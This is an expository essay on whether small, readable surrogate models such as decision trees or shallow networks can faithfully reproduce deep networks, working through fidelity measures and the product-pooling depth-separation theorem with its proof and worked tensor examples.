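# Depth separation and the faithfulness of small surrogate models of deep networks

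## What a surrogate is, and three meanings of "exponentially lossy"

A surrogate model is a simple model built to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, so that people can study the simple model instead. The complicated model is often a deep neural network, a function made of many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function (the activation). A trained network may have billions of weights, and a person could learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network rejected a loan application. A person can follow a decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions, so if the tree gives the same answers as the network, people may be tempted to treat it as an explanation of the network.

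In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik set out the task of using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that "classifies instances in the same way as the network". They used decision trees. Other researchers have used rule lists, sparse linear models and small shallow networks.

The original network, f, is the trained network to be explained, and the surrogate, g, is a simpler model that imitates it. Distillation here means training or constructing g from the outputs or weights of f. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used the word differently in 2015, for compressing an ensemble of networks into a single network that need not be interpretable. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023)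 distinguishes global surrogates, which imitate f over all its inputs, from local ones, which imitate it near a single input. Local imitation is easier because g only has to match f in a small region. Claims that depth makes imitation impossible are about global surrogates.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general recipe as a minimization. From a class of readable models, choose the g that makes

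L(g, f) + λR(g)

as small as possible, where L measures how badly g reproduces f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much error the user will accept for a simpler model. The two terms usually pull against each other. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) observes that surrogates of higher fidelity often grow in complexity and lose readability, and in ICO's *Annexe 3* the British data regulator calls the trade-off "seemingly unavoidable". How steep the trade-off is remains open in both.

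### Fidelity, loss and size

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the original's on a stated set or distribution of inputs. For classifiers, Craven and Shavlik measure it as the percentage of test examples on which the surrogate tree and the original network give the same answer. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it for a probability distribution as the chance that the two models agree on an input drawn from that distribution. A fidelity figure is incomplete without the inputs it was measured on, because the same two models can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs but on few unusual ones.

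Task accuracy differs from faithfulness because it compares a model with the truth, and the original network is sometimes wrong. A surrogate that corrects the network's errors therefore becomes more accurate but less faithful. Suppose a network is right on 90% of cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 95%. The surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether its disagreements replace right answers with wrong ones or correct the network's errors. Similarly, two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases, if they never make the same mistake. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) separates accuracy from faithfulness by computing the same score against the true outcome and against the network's output.

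Fidelity also doesn't cover how a model arrives at its outputs, and neither do theorems about depth, which concern only the outputs themselves. The tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) mimics the network's outputs but, by design, "works in a completely different way". *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of when one language model can stand in for another, therefore separates prediction fidelity from attribution fidelity, which is agreement about how much deleting part of the input changes the output.

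For a network with numerical outputs, the natural measure of failure is the mean squared difference between f and g, as a share of the error that the best constant guess would make:

loss(g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here E is the average over inputs x from the chosen distribution, and the variance Var(f(x)) is the mean squared error of always predicting the network's average output. A perfect copy has a loss of 0, and the best constant has a loss of 1. R² is 1 minus this loss. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses R² to score linear surrogates, and ICO suggests it for surrogates generally.

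Some theorems divide by E[f(x)²] instead, which is the mean squared error of always answering zero. The choice matters when the average output is far from zero. If a network's outputs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a surrogate that always answers 10 has a loss of 1 by the first measure and about 0.01 by the second, although it captures only the average.

The depth of a network is its number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has depth 2. Usage varies, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) counts only hidden layers and calls the same network 1-layer. The size of a network is its total number of hidden units, and its width is the number of units in a layer. For a decision tree, size is usually the number of questions. Depth is the number of questions on the longest path from the root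 to an answer, so "shallow" has unrelated meanings for trees and networks.

### The argument from depth

A depth separation is a proof that some function has a small deep network but no small shallower one of a stated kind. From results of this sort one can build a short argument against surrogates:

1. Deep networks of modest size compute functions for which a shallow network needs exponential size.
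2. A surrogate that people can read is small and shallow.
3. So a readable surrogate of a deep network must be badly wrong.

Versions of this claim are in print. According to *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), there is no guarantee that a simpler shallow model can imitate a deep network, and thus "there is always a gap" between the interpretation of the mimic and the mechanism of the target. That doesn't follow, because the lack of a guarantee means only that a gap is possible. A gap in mechanism may well exist, but it can exist even when every output matches. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from size alone, on the grounds that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, and compression on that scale loses the edge cases where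 the risks often lie. That is a plausible guess about large models, but the article gives no bound on how much a short description must lose.

Step 2 is partly a convention. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they counted the questions and symbols in a tree as a stand-in. A deep model with few connections might be easier to follow than a shallow one with thousands of units.

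Step 1 concerns the size of shallow networks, because they can approximate almost anything if they are large enough, a result called universal approximation. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer can come within any chosen error of any continuous function on the unit cube, if their activation is continuous and tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that any continuous activation works unless it is a polynomial. Mukherjee and Talukdar, who survey both theorems, also give a simple construction for one input. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal pieces and assigns one unit to each. The unit switches on where its piece begins and adds the function's change since the previous piece began. The sum is a staircase, and if the function's slope never exceeds C, about C/ε steps keep the staircase within ε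 of it. With d inputs, a similar construction with two hidden layers fills the cube with cells of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d units, which for ten inputs and δ = 0.1 is ten billion. But a better construction may exist. For functions whose Fourier transform falls off fast enough, Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that one hidden layer of m units can reduce the mean squared error in proportion to 1/m, with no d in the exponent. An exponential lower bound therefore needs its own proof, for a particular kind of function.

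### What can be exponential

The relative loss of the best surrogate cannot grow exponentially as the original network gets deeper or takes more inputs, although the phrase "exponentially lossy" suggests that it does. Any reasonable class of surrogates contains the constants, and the best constant has a relative loss of 1, so the best surrogate in the class has a loss of at most 1, however small the class is. A badly fitted surrogate can have a higher loss, but its user could predict the average output of f instead. If the outputs of f grow exponentially, the absolute error of the surrogate may grow with them, but so does the error of the constant. At most, a theorem could show that even the best small surrogate has a relative loss very close to 1.

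The size that a surrogate needs can grow without limit. Let N(ε) be the size of the smallest surrogate, within a stated class, whose loss is at most ε. The argument's conclusion has three readings, which differ greatly in strength.

(a) An exact copy needs exponential size: N(0) is exponential.

(b) Every small copy has some error above zero.

(c) Every small copy has error above a fixed constant: there is some ε₀, such as 0.1, for which N(ε₀) is already exponential.

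Reading (a) rules out small surrogates of the type Vidal and Ferry call faithful, which reproduce the original exactly over the whole input space or a stated part of it. It does not rule out the far more common type they call empirical, which has to match the original only on a finite set of examples. Reading (a) also implies (b) almost by definition, since a surrogate that is not exact must be wrong somewhere, but it does not establish how often or by how much.

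The best-known statement of (b) does not involve depth. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that "explanations must be wrong" because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. But a short program can return the same answers as a long one without being the same program. The paper allows for this by classing an original that has such a short equivalent as interpretable. The remaining claim does not specify how often an explanation must be wrong. A surrogate that errs once in a million cases satisfies it, whereas the paper warns about explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time.

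Only (c) justifies the words "badly wrong". A toy case shows how far (b) can fall short of that. The original is a single threshold unit that returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. The surrogates are networks of ReLU units, which return their input when it is positive and 0 when it is not. Every ReLU network is continuous and the threshold function jumps at zero, so no surrogate of any size is exact. Yet two ReLU units can form a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of width δ around zero, with a loss of δ/6, which is below 0.2% at δ = 0.01. So N(0) is infinite, while N(ε) is at most 2 for every small positive ε.

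"Exponential" also describes growth across a family of functions, indexed by the number of inputs or by depth, not a single network. For a particular network, the size of the bound depends on its constants. A lower bound of 2^(n/100) units is exponential in the number of inputs n, but for a digit image of 784 pixels it is only about 230 units.

### Assumptions that change the answer

Whether a theorem supports (c) for a trained network depends on the theorem's conditions, including which weights it covers. A separation may hold for one constructed function at each input size, or for some region of weight settings. The tensor theorem for product-pooling networks, which are convolutional networks that multiply where ordinary ones take a maximum, covers all settings except a negligible set. A result about one constructed function proves that hard cases exist but not that training ever produces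 them. Training also matters for the surrogate. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that approximation theory describes what networks can represent before training is considered. A small, accurate surrogate may therefore exist and still be hard to find.

The choice of activation alone can prevent a surrogate from being accurate at any width. If its units square their inputs, a network with one hidden layer can only compute polynomials of degree two or less. Its error on a cubic function will always be at least some fixed amount, and this failure doesn't involve exponential growth.

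The choice of error measure can also reverse the conclusion about a surrogate. The ramp above, which uses two ReLU units, is nearly perfect by mean squared error. But by worst-case error, no ReLU surrogate of any size beats the constant ½, because any continuous function must miss the threshold's jump by at least ½ somewhere near zero, and the constant is never off by more than that.

Even for a fixed original, the accuracy a surrogate can reach and the size it needs depend on both the class of surrogate and the distribution of inputs. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the original outputs "yes" inside a ball of radius 1 and "no" outside it. The surrogate is a decision tree that tests, at each step, which side of a flat boundary the input lies on. If all the boundaries must be perpendicular to the same axis, the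 tree cannot distinguish points that differ only along the other axes, and for some input distributions some error remains however large the tree is. If the boundaries may face in any direction, trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but Bressan and colleagues expect the necessary tree to grow as the inputs concentrate near the surface of the ball. If no inputs fall in a shell of some fixed thickness just outside the surface, a tree whose depth depends only on that thickness and the number of dimensions makes no errors. Similarly, a lower bound for shallow ReLU networks does not apply to decision trees unless its proof covers them too.

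## Product-pooling networks: the theorem that separates deep from shallow

Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, proved a depth separation for product-pooling networks, which the paper calls convolutional arithmetic circuits. If the weights of a deep network of this kind are drawn at random, then with probability one a network with a single hidden layer can copy it exactly only if that layer is exponentially wide. The separation therefore holds for nearly every weight setting, not just for one constructed function. Product-pooling networks multiply values instead of taking a maximum, so each one corresponds to a tensor, and the width of a shallow copy corresponds to a rank of that tensor.

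### Tensors, CP rank and matricization

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of indices it has, so a vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. A tensor of order N whose indices each take M values has M^N entries. With two values per index, a tensor of order 4 has 16 entries and one of order 32 has more than four billion.

The simplest tensors are outer products of vectors, in which every entry is a product of one number from each vector. The outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 4), written (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4), is the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Including a third vector, (1, 10), gives an order-3 tensor with two slices, which are this matrix and 10 times this matrix. Outer products of nonzero vectors have rank 1. Every tensor can be written as a sum of rank-1 tensors, called a CP decomposition (from the older names CANDECOMP and PARAFAC). The CP rank is the smallest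 number of terms needed, and for a matrix it equals the ordinary rank.

In Cohen and colleagues' phrase "CP (rank-1) decomposition", "rank-1" describes each term in the sum, not the whole tensor. With Z terms, a CP decomposition can represent any tensor of CP rank up to Z, and M^N terms are always enough. Shallow networks are therefore not limited to rank-1 tensors. If they were, a theorem separating them from deep networks would be almost trivial.

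A Hierarchical Tucker (HT) decomposition builds a tensor in stages. It combines neighbouring vectors into matrices, neighbouring matrices into tensors of order 4, and so on up a binary tree. At each stage it takes outer products of pairs and adds them with weights. Take the order-4 tensor T whose entry T[i, j, k, l] is 1 if i = j and k = l, and 0 otherwise, where each index is 1 or 2. Write e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The HT construction needs two terms at the first stage and one at the second:

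φ = e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂, then T = φ ⊗ φ.

To get a CP decomposition, one can multiply out the brackets, which gives four terms:

T = e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₁⊗e₁⊗e₂⊗e₂ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂.

Perhaps some cleverer choice of vectors would do it in three. Matricization rules that out. It rearranges a tensor into a matrix by splitting the indices into two groups, one to label the rows and one to label the columns. If i and k label the rows of T, and j and l the columns, the result is the identity matrix:

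| Row (i, k) | (j, l) = (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 4. The rank of a matricization never exceeds the number of CP terms, as the proof below shows, so T has CP rank exactly 4. If i and j instead index the rows and k and l the columns, every row is either zero or (1, 0, 0, 1), and the rank is 1. A split with low rank therefore doesn't prove that the CP rank is low, though one split with high rank is enough to prove that it is high.

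### How the networks correspond to the decompositions

The networks take an input made of N pieces x₁, …, x_N, such as the patches of an image. A first layer applies the same M functions f₁, …, f_M to every patch, which gives M·N feature values. The functions might be Gaussian bumps or ordinary neurons. The network's score for a class is then a weighted sum over every way of choosing one feature from each patch:

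h(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ A[d₁, …, d_N] · f_{d₁}(x₁) · f_{d₂}(x₂) · … · f_{d_N}(x_N)

The coefficients A[d₁, …, d_N] form a tensor of order N with M values per index. Each class has its own tensor, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Cohen and colleagues estimate from studies of image statistics that about 100 features suffice for natural images. With 32 patches, each tensor would have 10^64 coefficients, too many to store, so a practical network has to represent it in compressed form.

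Suppose that A has a CP decomposition with Z terms. The long sum then factors:

h(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ_z a_z · Π_i ( Σ_d v_{z,i}[d] · f_d(x_i) )

This expression describes a network with one hidden layer. The inner sum is a weighted sum of the features of patch i and gives the value of channel z at that patch. The product multiplies the channel's values over all N patches, which is global product pooling. The outer sum is a linear output. The hidden layer has width Z, the number of CP terms, so the smallest shallow network that computes h exactly has a width equal to the CP rank of A.

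An HT decomposition gives a deep network in the same way, except that each layer multiplies only pairs of neighbours. The first hidden layer reduces N positions to N/2, the next to N/4, and after log₂ N hidden layers one position remains. Between poolings, the network takes weighted sums across channels. For 32 patches, the deep network has five hidden layers (depth 6), while the shallow network has one (depth 2). These counts treat the feature values as inputs. If neurons compute the features, both networks gain a layer.

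For two features and four patches, the tensor T gives the score

[f₁(x₁)f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₁)f₂(x₂)] · [f₁(x₃)f₁(x₄) + f₂(x₃)f₂(x₄)].

The deep network computes each bracket and multiplies the results, whereas the shallow network has to multiply the brackets out. *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks* (Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets, 2017) gives a more natural function of this kind. The function measures the similarity of two sequences by taking the inner product of their first vectors, then of their second vectors, and so on, and multiplying the results. If the two sequences contain d vectors in total, each with n numbers, there are d/2 brackets of n terms each, and multiplying them out gives n^(d/2) terms.

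Conversely, a deep network needs few extra weights to copy a shallow one. It can copy any shallow network of width Z if all its layers have width Z, because its later layers can pass each channel along. With Y classes, the shallow network has N·M·Z + Z·Y weights, and the deep copy adds about N·Z² weights.

### The theorem and its proof

Let r₀ be the number of channels in the deep network's first hidden layer, and r the smaller of r₀ and M. Cohen and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the deep network's coefficient tensor has CP rank at least r^(N/2) for all settings of the weights except a set of measure zero. A set of measure zero has no volume in the space of weights, just as a line has no area in a plane, so weights drawn at random from any continuous distribution fall outside it with probability one.

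For 32 patches and r = 2, the bound is 2^16, or 65,536 channels. A shallow network with that many channels has about 4.3 million weights, compared with 250 for a deep network with two features, two channels in every layer and one output. The bound does not depend on the widths of the later layers, so it would be the same if each had a single channel.

The theorem also holds when the deep network shares its weights across positions, as an ordinary convolutional network does, while the shallow network can use different weights at each patch. If the shallow copy also shared its weights, it could produce only symmetric tensors, whose entries stay the same when their indices are reordered. Its output would then not depend on the order of the patches, however wide the network was.

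The proof first shows that a tensor with Z CP terms has a matricization of rank at most Z. The odd-numbered indices label the rows of the matrix, and the even-numbered ones label the columns. For a rank-1 tensor, the odd-numbered vectors combine into one long column and the even-numbered vectors into one long row, and the matrix is their product, which has rank 1. Matricization only moves entries around, so the matricization of a sum is the sum of the matricizations. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so Z terms give a matrix of rank at most Z. The remaining step is to show that the deep network's tensor, arranged in this way, has rank at least r^(N/2).

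At the first hidden layer, each pair of patches has a matrix U D Vᵀ. The columns of U and V are the weight vectors for the left and right patch, and D is a diagonal matrix of mixing weights. U and V each have M rows and r₀ columns, so the rank is at most r = min(M, r₀). To show that the rank almost always equals r, Cohen and colleagues take the determinant of the top-left r × r block, which is a polynomial in the weights. The determinant is 1 when U and V have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and D is the identity, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere and therefore vanishes only on a set of measure zero. The block is thus invertible for almost all weights, and the rank is r.

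Each later layer multiplies neighbouring pieces. Matricization turns the outer product of two tensors into the Kronecker product of their matrices, which replaces every entry of one matrix with that entry times the other matrix. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so every pooling step squares the rank. With r = 2 and 32 patches, the rank goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

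A layer adds up several of these Kronecker products with weights, and they might cancel. For example, if two channels both give the 4 × 4 identity matrix and the network mixes them with weights c₁ and c₂, the determinant of the mixture is (c₁ + c₂)⁴. This is zero only when c₂ = −c₁, which is a line in the plane of possible weights. The polynomial argument shows that, in general, if at least one of the matrices has the required rank, the mixture falls below that rank only on a set of weights of measure zero.

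The bound is also tight when r₀ is at most M. Every channel after the first pooling is a weighted sum of the same r₀ products at each of the N/2 pairs of patches, so expanding the output gives at most r₀^(N/2) distinct terms. A shallow network of that width can therefore reproduce the deep one exactly.

### What follows about approximate copies

Theorem 1 establishes reading (a), that an exact copy needs exponential size. It doesn't follow immediately that smaller copies must stay some distance away, because tensors of low CP rank can come arbitrarily close to a tensor of higher CP rank. The tensor

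W = e₁⊗e₁⊗e₂ + e₁⊗e₂⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁

has CP rank 3. Now let u = e₁ + t·e₂ for a small number t, and take (u⊗u⊗u − e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁)/t. This has only two terms, and none of its entries differs from that of W by more than t. As t shrinks, tensors of rank 2 approach W as closely as one likes, although none of them reaches it.

By contrast, if every matrix in a convergent sequence has rank at most k, so does the limit. This is because a matrix has rank at most k when every square submatrix larger than k × k has determinant zero, and that property carries over to the limit. The proof of Theorem 1 uses matrix rank, so it also restricts how closely any narrower shallow network can approximate the deep one. Corollary 2 of Cohen and colleagues states that, with probability one, a shallow network with fewer than r^(N/2) channels cannot approximate the deep network's score "arbitrarily well", where the error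 is the squared difference integrated over all inputs.

The words "arbitrarily well" are essential because the proof shows only that, for each deep network, there is some ε > 0 such that every narrower shallow network has an error above ε. It gives no value for ε, which may differ for every setting of the weights and may shrink towards zero as the number of patches grows. This ε is also an absolute error, so multiplying the deep network's output weights by 0.001 reduces it by a factor of a million, although the network still ranks the classes in the same order. The proof cannot give a stronger bound because it uses only the fact that a determinant is nonzero, whether that determinant is one or one billionth.

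Corollary 2 therefore establishes reading (b), that every small copy has some error, but not reading (c), that the error stays above a fixed constant. Rank alone can't establish (c), because the size of the error depends on the sizes of the tensor's components, and rank only counts them.

The paper's abstract suggests the stronger conclusion because it describes functions that require exponential size "to be realized (or even approximated)" by a shallow network, and leaves out "arbitrarily well". Khrulkov and colleagues, whose theorem has the same form, are more careful in their introduction and write that a shallow network needs exponential width to "(exactly) emulate" a recurrent one.

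### Copies with fewer layers

A readable copy may have more than one hidden layer, and in an appendix Cohen and colleagues generalize the theorem to cover such copies. Their truncated networks pool in pairs for a while and then multiply together everything that remains in one step. Let L = log₂ N be the full number of hidden layers and L₂ the number in the copy. For almost all weights of a deeper original, the copy needs at least

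r^(2^(L − L₂))

channels in its last hidden layer. Here r is the smallest of M and the widths of the original's first L₂ hidden layers. The proof merges the indices inside each remaining piece, so that the piece becomes a single long vector. The copy is then a CP decomposition of a tensor of lower order, and the earlier argument applies to it.

For an original with 32 patches, five hidden layers (depth 6) and r = 2, the bounds are as follows.

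| Hidden layers in the copy | Depth of the copy | Pieces multiplied in the last step | Minimum channels in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 256 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 65,536 |

The bound is doubly exponential in the number of layers removed, as Cohen and colleagues emphasize, but it is low when few layers are removed. For a five-layer network two channels wide, a copy with one layer fewer needs at least four channels in its last hidden layer, and a copy with two fewer needs at least 16. A low lower bound doesn't guarantee that a small copy exists, but here one does, at least if the copy may use different weights at different positions. If every layer of the original has two channels, multiplying out only the brackets from the removed layers gives an exact copy with the number of channels in the table.

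The bound is higher for wider networks. With r = 100, it is 10,000 channels for one removed layer and 100 million for two. But for a fixed number of removed layers, the bound is a fixed power of r and doesn't grow with the number of patches, N. Only copies with nearly all of the layers removed need a width exponential in N.

The number of channels needed to make up for one missing layer also depends on the depth of the original. An original with two hidden layers already multiplies 16 pieces in its last step, and by the same formula a copy with one hidden layer needs 65,536 channels. Anyone who argues from depth therefore has to specify how many layers a "shallow" copy has, because the theorem gives a strong bound for one hidden layer and almost none for a copy that is slightly shallower than a full-depth original.

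### Recurrent and Tucker networks

Khrulkov and colleagues extended the theorem to a kind of recurrent network that reads the patches one at a time and updates a hidden state by multiplication. Its coefficient tensor has a tensor-train (TT) decomposition, in which every entry is a product of matrices, one chosen by each index. They proved that, for an even number d of patches, almost every such network has a coefficient tensor of CP rank at least q^(d/2), where q is the smaller of the network's width and the number of features. Their proof is shorter than the original. Polynomial equations define the set of TT tensors of bounded width, and this set cannot be split into smaller sets defined the same way. A single example with a high-rank matricization therefore proves the claim for almost all of these tensors. Their example is the product of brackets described above, whose matricization contains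 a large identity matrix.

They also collect bounds for converting one deep form into another. A pairwise network needs a width of at most r² to copy a recurrent one of width r. A recurrent network needs a width of at most r^(log₂(d)/2) to copy a pairwise one of width r, which is less than 6 for d = 32 patches and r = 2. A surrogate can therefore replace a tree of multiplications with a chain using little extra width, and it needs exponential width only when it has to do all the multiplying in one step.

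*Tucker Decomposition Network* (Liu, Pan and Ng, 2019) uses a Tucker decomposition as the deep network. It transforms each index with its own matrix and combines the results through a central "core" tensor. If the core has N indices with J values each, and N is even, the CP rank is at least J^(N/2) for almost all weights. Unlike the HT result, this bound doesn't show that a shallow copy must be larger than the original, because the core itself has J^N entries. With J = 2 and N = 32, the core has 4.3 billion entries, whereas a shallow network with 65,536 channels and two features has 4.3 million weights. Liu and colleagues point out that a deeper network could compress the core further, which would make the comparison more like the HT case.

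### What the theorem assumes

The proofs depend on product pooling because they need multiplication to turn networks into tensors. When computed with logarithms to avoid numerical overflow, product-pooling networks become an architecture called SimNets, which Cohen and colleagues report performed about as well as the best convolutional networks of the time on several image benchmarks. But most networks in use are of other kinds, and Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) caution in their review of this literature, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, that results of this type do not necessarily apply to more common architectures. For convolutional networks with ReLU units and max pooling, Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017) find in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* that the separation holds for only some weights.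 *Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar finding for recurrent networks.

Corollary 2 also requires the original and the copy to use the same M features, which must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The original's score can be written as a sum of products, each a function of the odd-numbered patches times a function of the even-numbered ones. The 2017 overview by Cohen and colleagues shows that the smallest possible number of products equals the rank of the odd-even matricization. A shallow copy with Z channels is a sum of Z such products as long as each of its features depends on a single patch. Even with newly trained features, it therefore needs at least as many channels as this rank to match the original's score exactly.

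Features that cover two neighbouring patches do help. In the bracket example, each bracket becomes a single feature, so one channel is enough for the whole function, whatever the number of patches. For a typical deep network with 32 patches and r = 2, such features reduce the bound from 65,536 channels to 256. The theorem also assumes that pooling windows do not overlap in either the original or the copy. The overview shows that, for some functions, networks without overlaps have to be disproportionately larger than networks with them. A copy with overlapping windows may therefore be smaller than the bound allows.

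The copy must also have the CP form or one of the truncated forms. Decision trees, sparse linear models and small ReLU networks with ordinary connections have none of these forms, so the proof gives no minimum size for them.

The integral in Corollary 2 runs over all inputs and gives no special weight to those that occur in practice. On a finite set of examples, the exponential bound no longer applies. Rank-1 tensors span the whole space of tensors, so for any n inputs, a combination of at most n rank-1 tensors reproduces the original network's n scores exactly. On 10,000 test images, a shallow network with 10,000 channels can match any deep network in the family, even if the bound for an exact copy is in the billions. The shallow network may be wildly wrong on all other images, but the theorem does not imply that the surrogates Vidal and Ferry call empirical must be exponentially large.

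The assumption that most affects trained networks is that the weights are generic, meaning they lie outside the exceptional set of measure zero. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that the functions that fit natural data may lie in that set. To look for signs of this, they trained recurrent TT networks and shallow CP networks on images, using patches of 8 × 8 pixels and four trainable features. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, both kinds classified all the training images correctly and reached 95% test accuracy with widths below 5, which the researchers took as a sign that the task was too easy to be informative. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, the best test accuracy was 45% for the recurrent networks and 20% for the shallow ones. But the recurrent networks' advantage in the width needed to fit the training images was only polynomial.

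This is weak evidence about copying, because the experiment compared how well each network fitted the correct labels and didn't train any shallow network to imitate a recurrent one. Khrulkov and colleagues also note that training may have failed to find good shallow networks that exist, and some of their wider shallow networks did perform worse than narrower ones. Anyone looking for a surrogate of this form would face the same problem. Finding the CP rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a best approximation of lower CP rank may not exist, as with the tensor W.

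The theorem could also matter little in practice for a trained network that is close to the exceptional set but not in it. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) explores whether training tends to keep the ranks in a hierarchical decomposition low even when the training objective doesn't call for it. If it does, many channels of a trained network may contribute almost nothing. If those contributions are not exactly zero, an exact copy can still need exponential width under Theorem 1, while a much narrower copy that drops those channels has a very small error.

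## Two tensors with the same rank and very different loss

How much a narrow copy loses depends on the size of the components it drops. Two functions can need equally wide shallow networks for an exact copy, yet lose very different amounts in a narrow one. Take 32 inputs, each +1 or −1, in 16 neighbouring pairs, and the function

f(x) = (1 + δ·x₁x₂) · (1 + δ·x₃x₄) · … · (1 + δ·x₃₁x₃₂).

With δ = 1, each agreeing pair multiplies the output by 2 and each disagreeing pair multiplies it by 0, so f is 65,536 if all 16 pairs agree and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1, each agreeing pair raises the output by 10% and each disagreeing pair lowers it by 10%.

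A product-pooling network with two features per input, the constant 1 and x itself, can compute either function. The coefficients of one bracket form a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix B with diagonal entries 1 and δ, so the coefficient tensor of f is B ⊗ B ⊗ … ⊗ B, with 16 factors. B has rank 2 whenever δ is not zero. By the same argument that showed that the tensor T has CP rank 4, the coefficient tensor of f has CP rank 2^16, or 65,536, whether δ is 1, 0.1 or one billionth.

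### What the best narrow copy loses

Every matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices whose column vectors are mutually perpendicular, as are their row vectors. The sizes of these components are the matrix's singular values, and their squares add up to its squared norm, the sum of its squared entries. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which *The Fascinating World of 2 × 2 × 2 Tensors* (2025) describes, the best approximation of rank Z keeps the Z largest components. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values it drops.

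B has singular values 1 and δ. The odd-even matricization of the tensor is a Kronecker product of 16 copies of B, so its singular values are the products of one singular value from each copy, and δ^k occurs C(16, k) times. The tensor's squared norm is (1 + δ²)^16. With δ = 1, all 65,536 singular values equal 1. With δ = 0.1, the squared norm is 1.1726, of which the largest component contributes 1.

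The matricization of a shallow network of width Z has rank at most Z, so the network's error cannot be lower than the Eckart–Young error, but here it can equal it. Multiplying out the brackets gives terms such as 1, δ·x₁x₂ and δ²·x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each term is a rank-1 tensor, and the matricizations of these terms are the singular components used in the Eckart–Young theorem. A network that keeps the Z largest terms therefore has the lowest possible error for its width. The table gives this network's loss as a share of the squared error of always outputting zero, for independent inputs that are equally likely to be +1 or −1.

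| Terms kept | Loss with δ = 1 | Loss with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 14.7% |
| 17 | 99.97% | 1.1% |
| 137 | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 0.001% |

The average output is 1 in both cases, and the first term is that constant. If we measure loss against the best constant instead of zero, the losses with δ = 0.1 are 100% for one term, 7.3% for 17 terms and 0.3% for 137 terms. The losses with δ = 1 hardly change.

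For most tensors, no CP sum reaches the Eckart–Young error. De Silva and Lim's *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* shows that the Eckart–Young theorem has no general counterpart for tensors of order 3 or higher, because a best approximation may not exist, as with the tensor W. The singular values of a matricization therefore give only a lower bound on the loss of a narrow shallow copy. This bound is still more informative than the rank, since a rank of 65,536 is compatible with every figure in the table.

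### How the number of terms grows

With n pairs instead of 16, the squared singular values, as shares of their total, are the probabilities of sequences of n coin flips. Each flip comes up heads with probability q = δ²/(1 + δ²) and tails with probability p = 1/(1 + δ²). Keeping the largest terms until they make up 90% of the squared norm is like listing the likeliest sequences until their probabilities add up to 90%. In data compression, the standard count of such sequences is roughly 2^(nH), where

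H = −p·log₂ p − q·log₂ q

is the entropy of one flip in bits. The exponent has a correction of order √n, which is large for a coin as lopsided as this one. With δ = 1, H is 1 bit, and with δ = 0.1 it is about 0.08 bits. The next table uses δ = 0.1.

| Pairs | CP rank | Terms needed for a 10% loss | 2^(nH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4,400 | 260 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | about 6 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

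So for any fixed δ above zero, a shallow copy with a 10% loss again needs exponentially many channels once n is large, which is reading (c). A small δ only delays this, though for 16 pairs seven channels are still enough.

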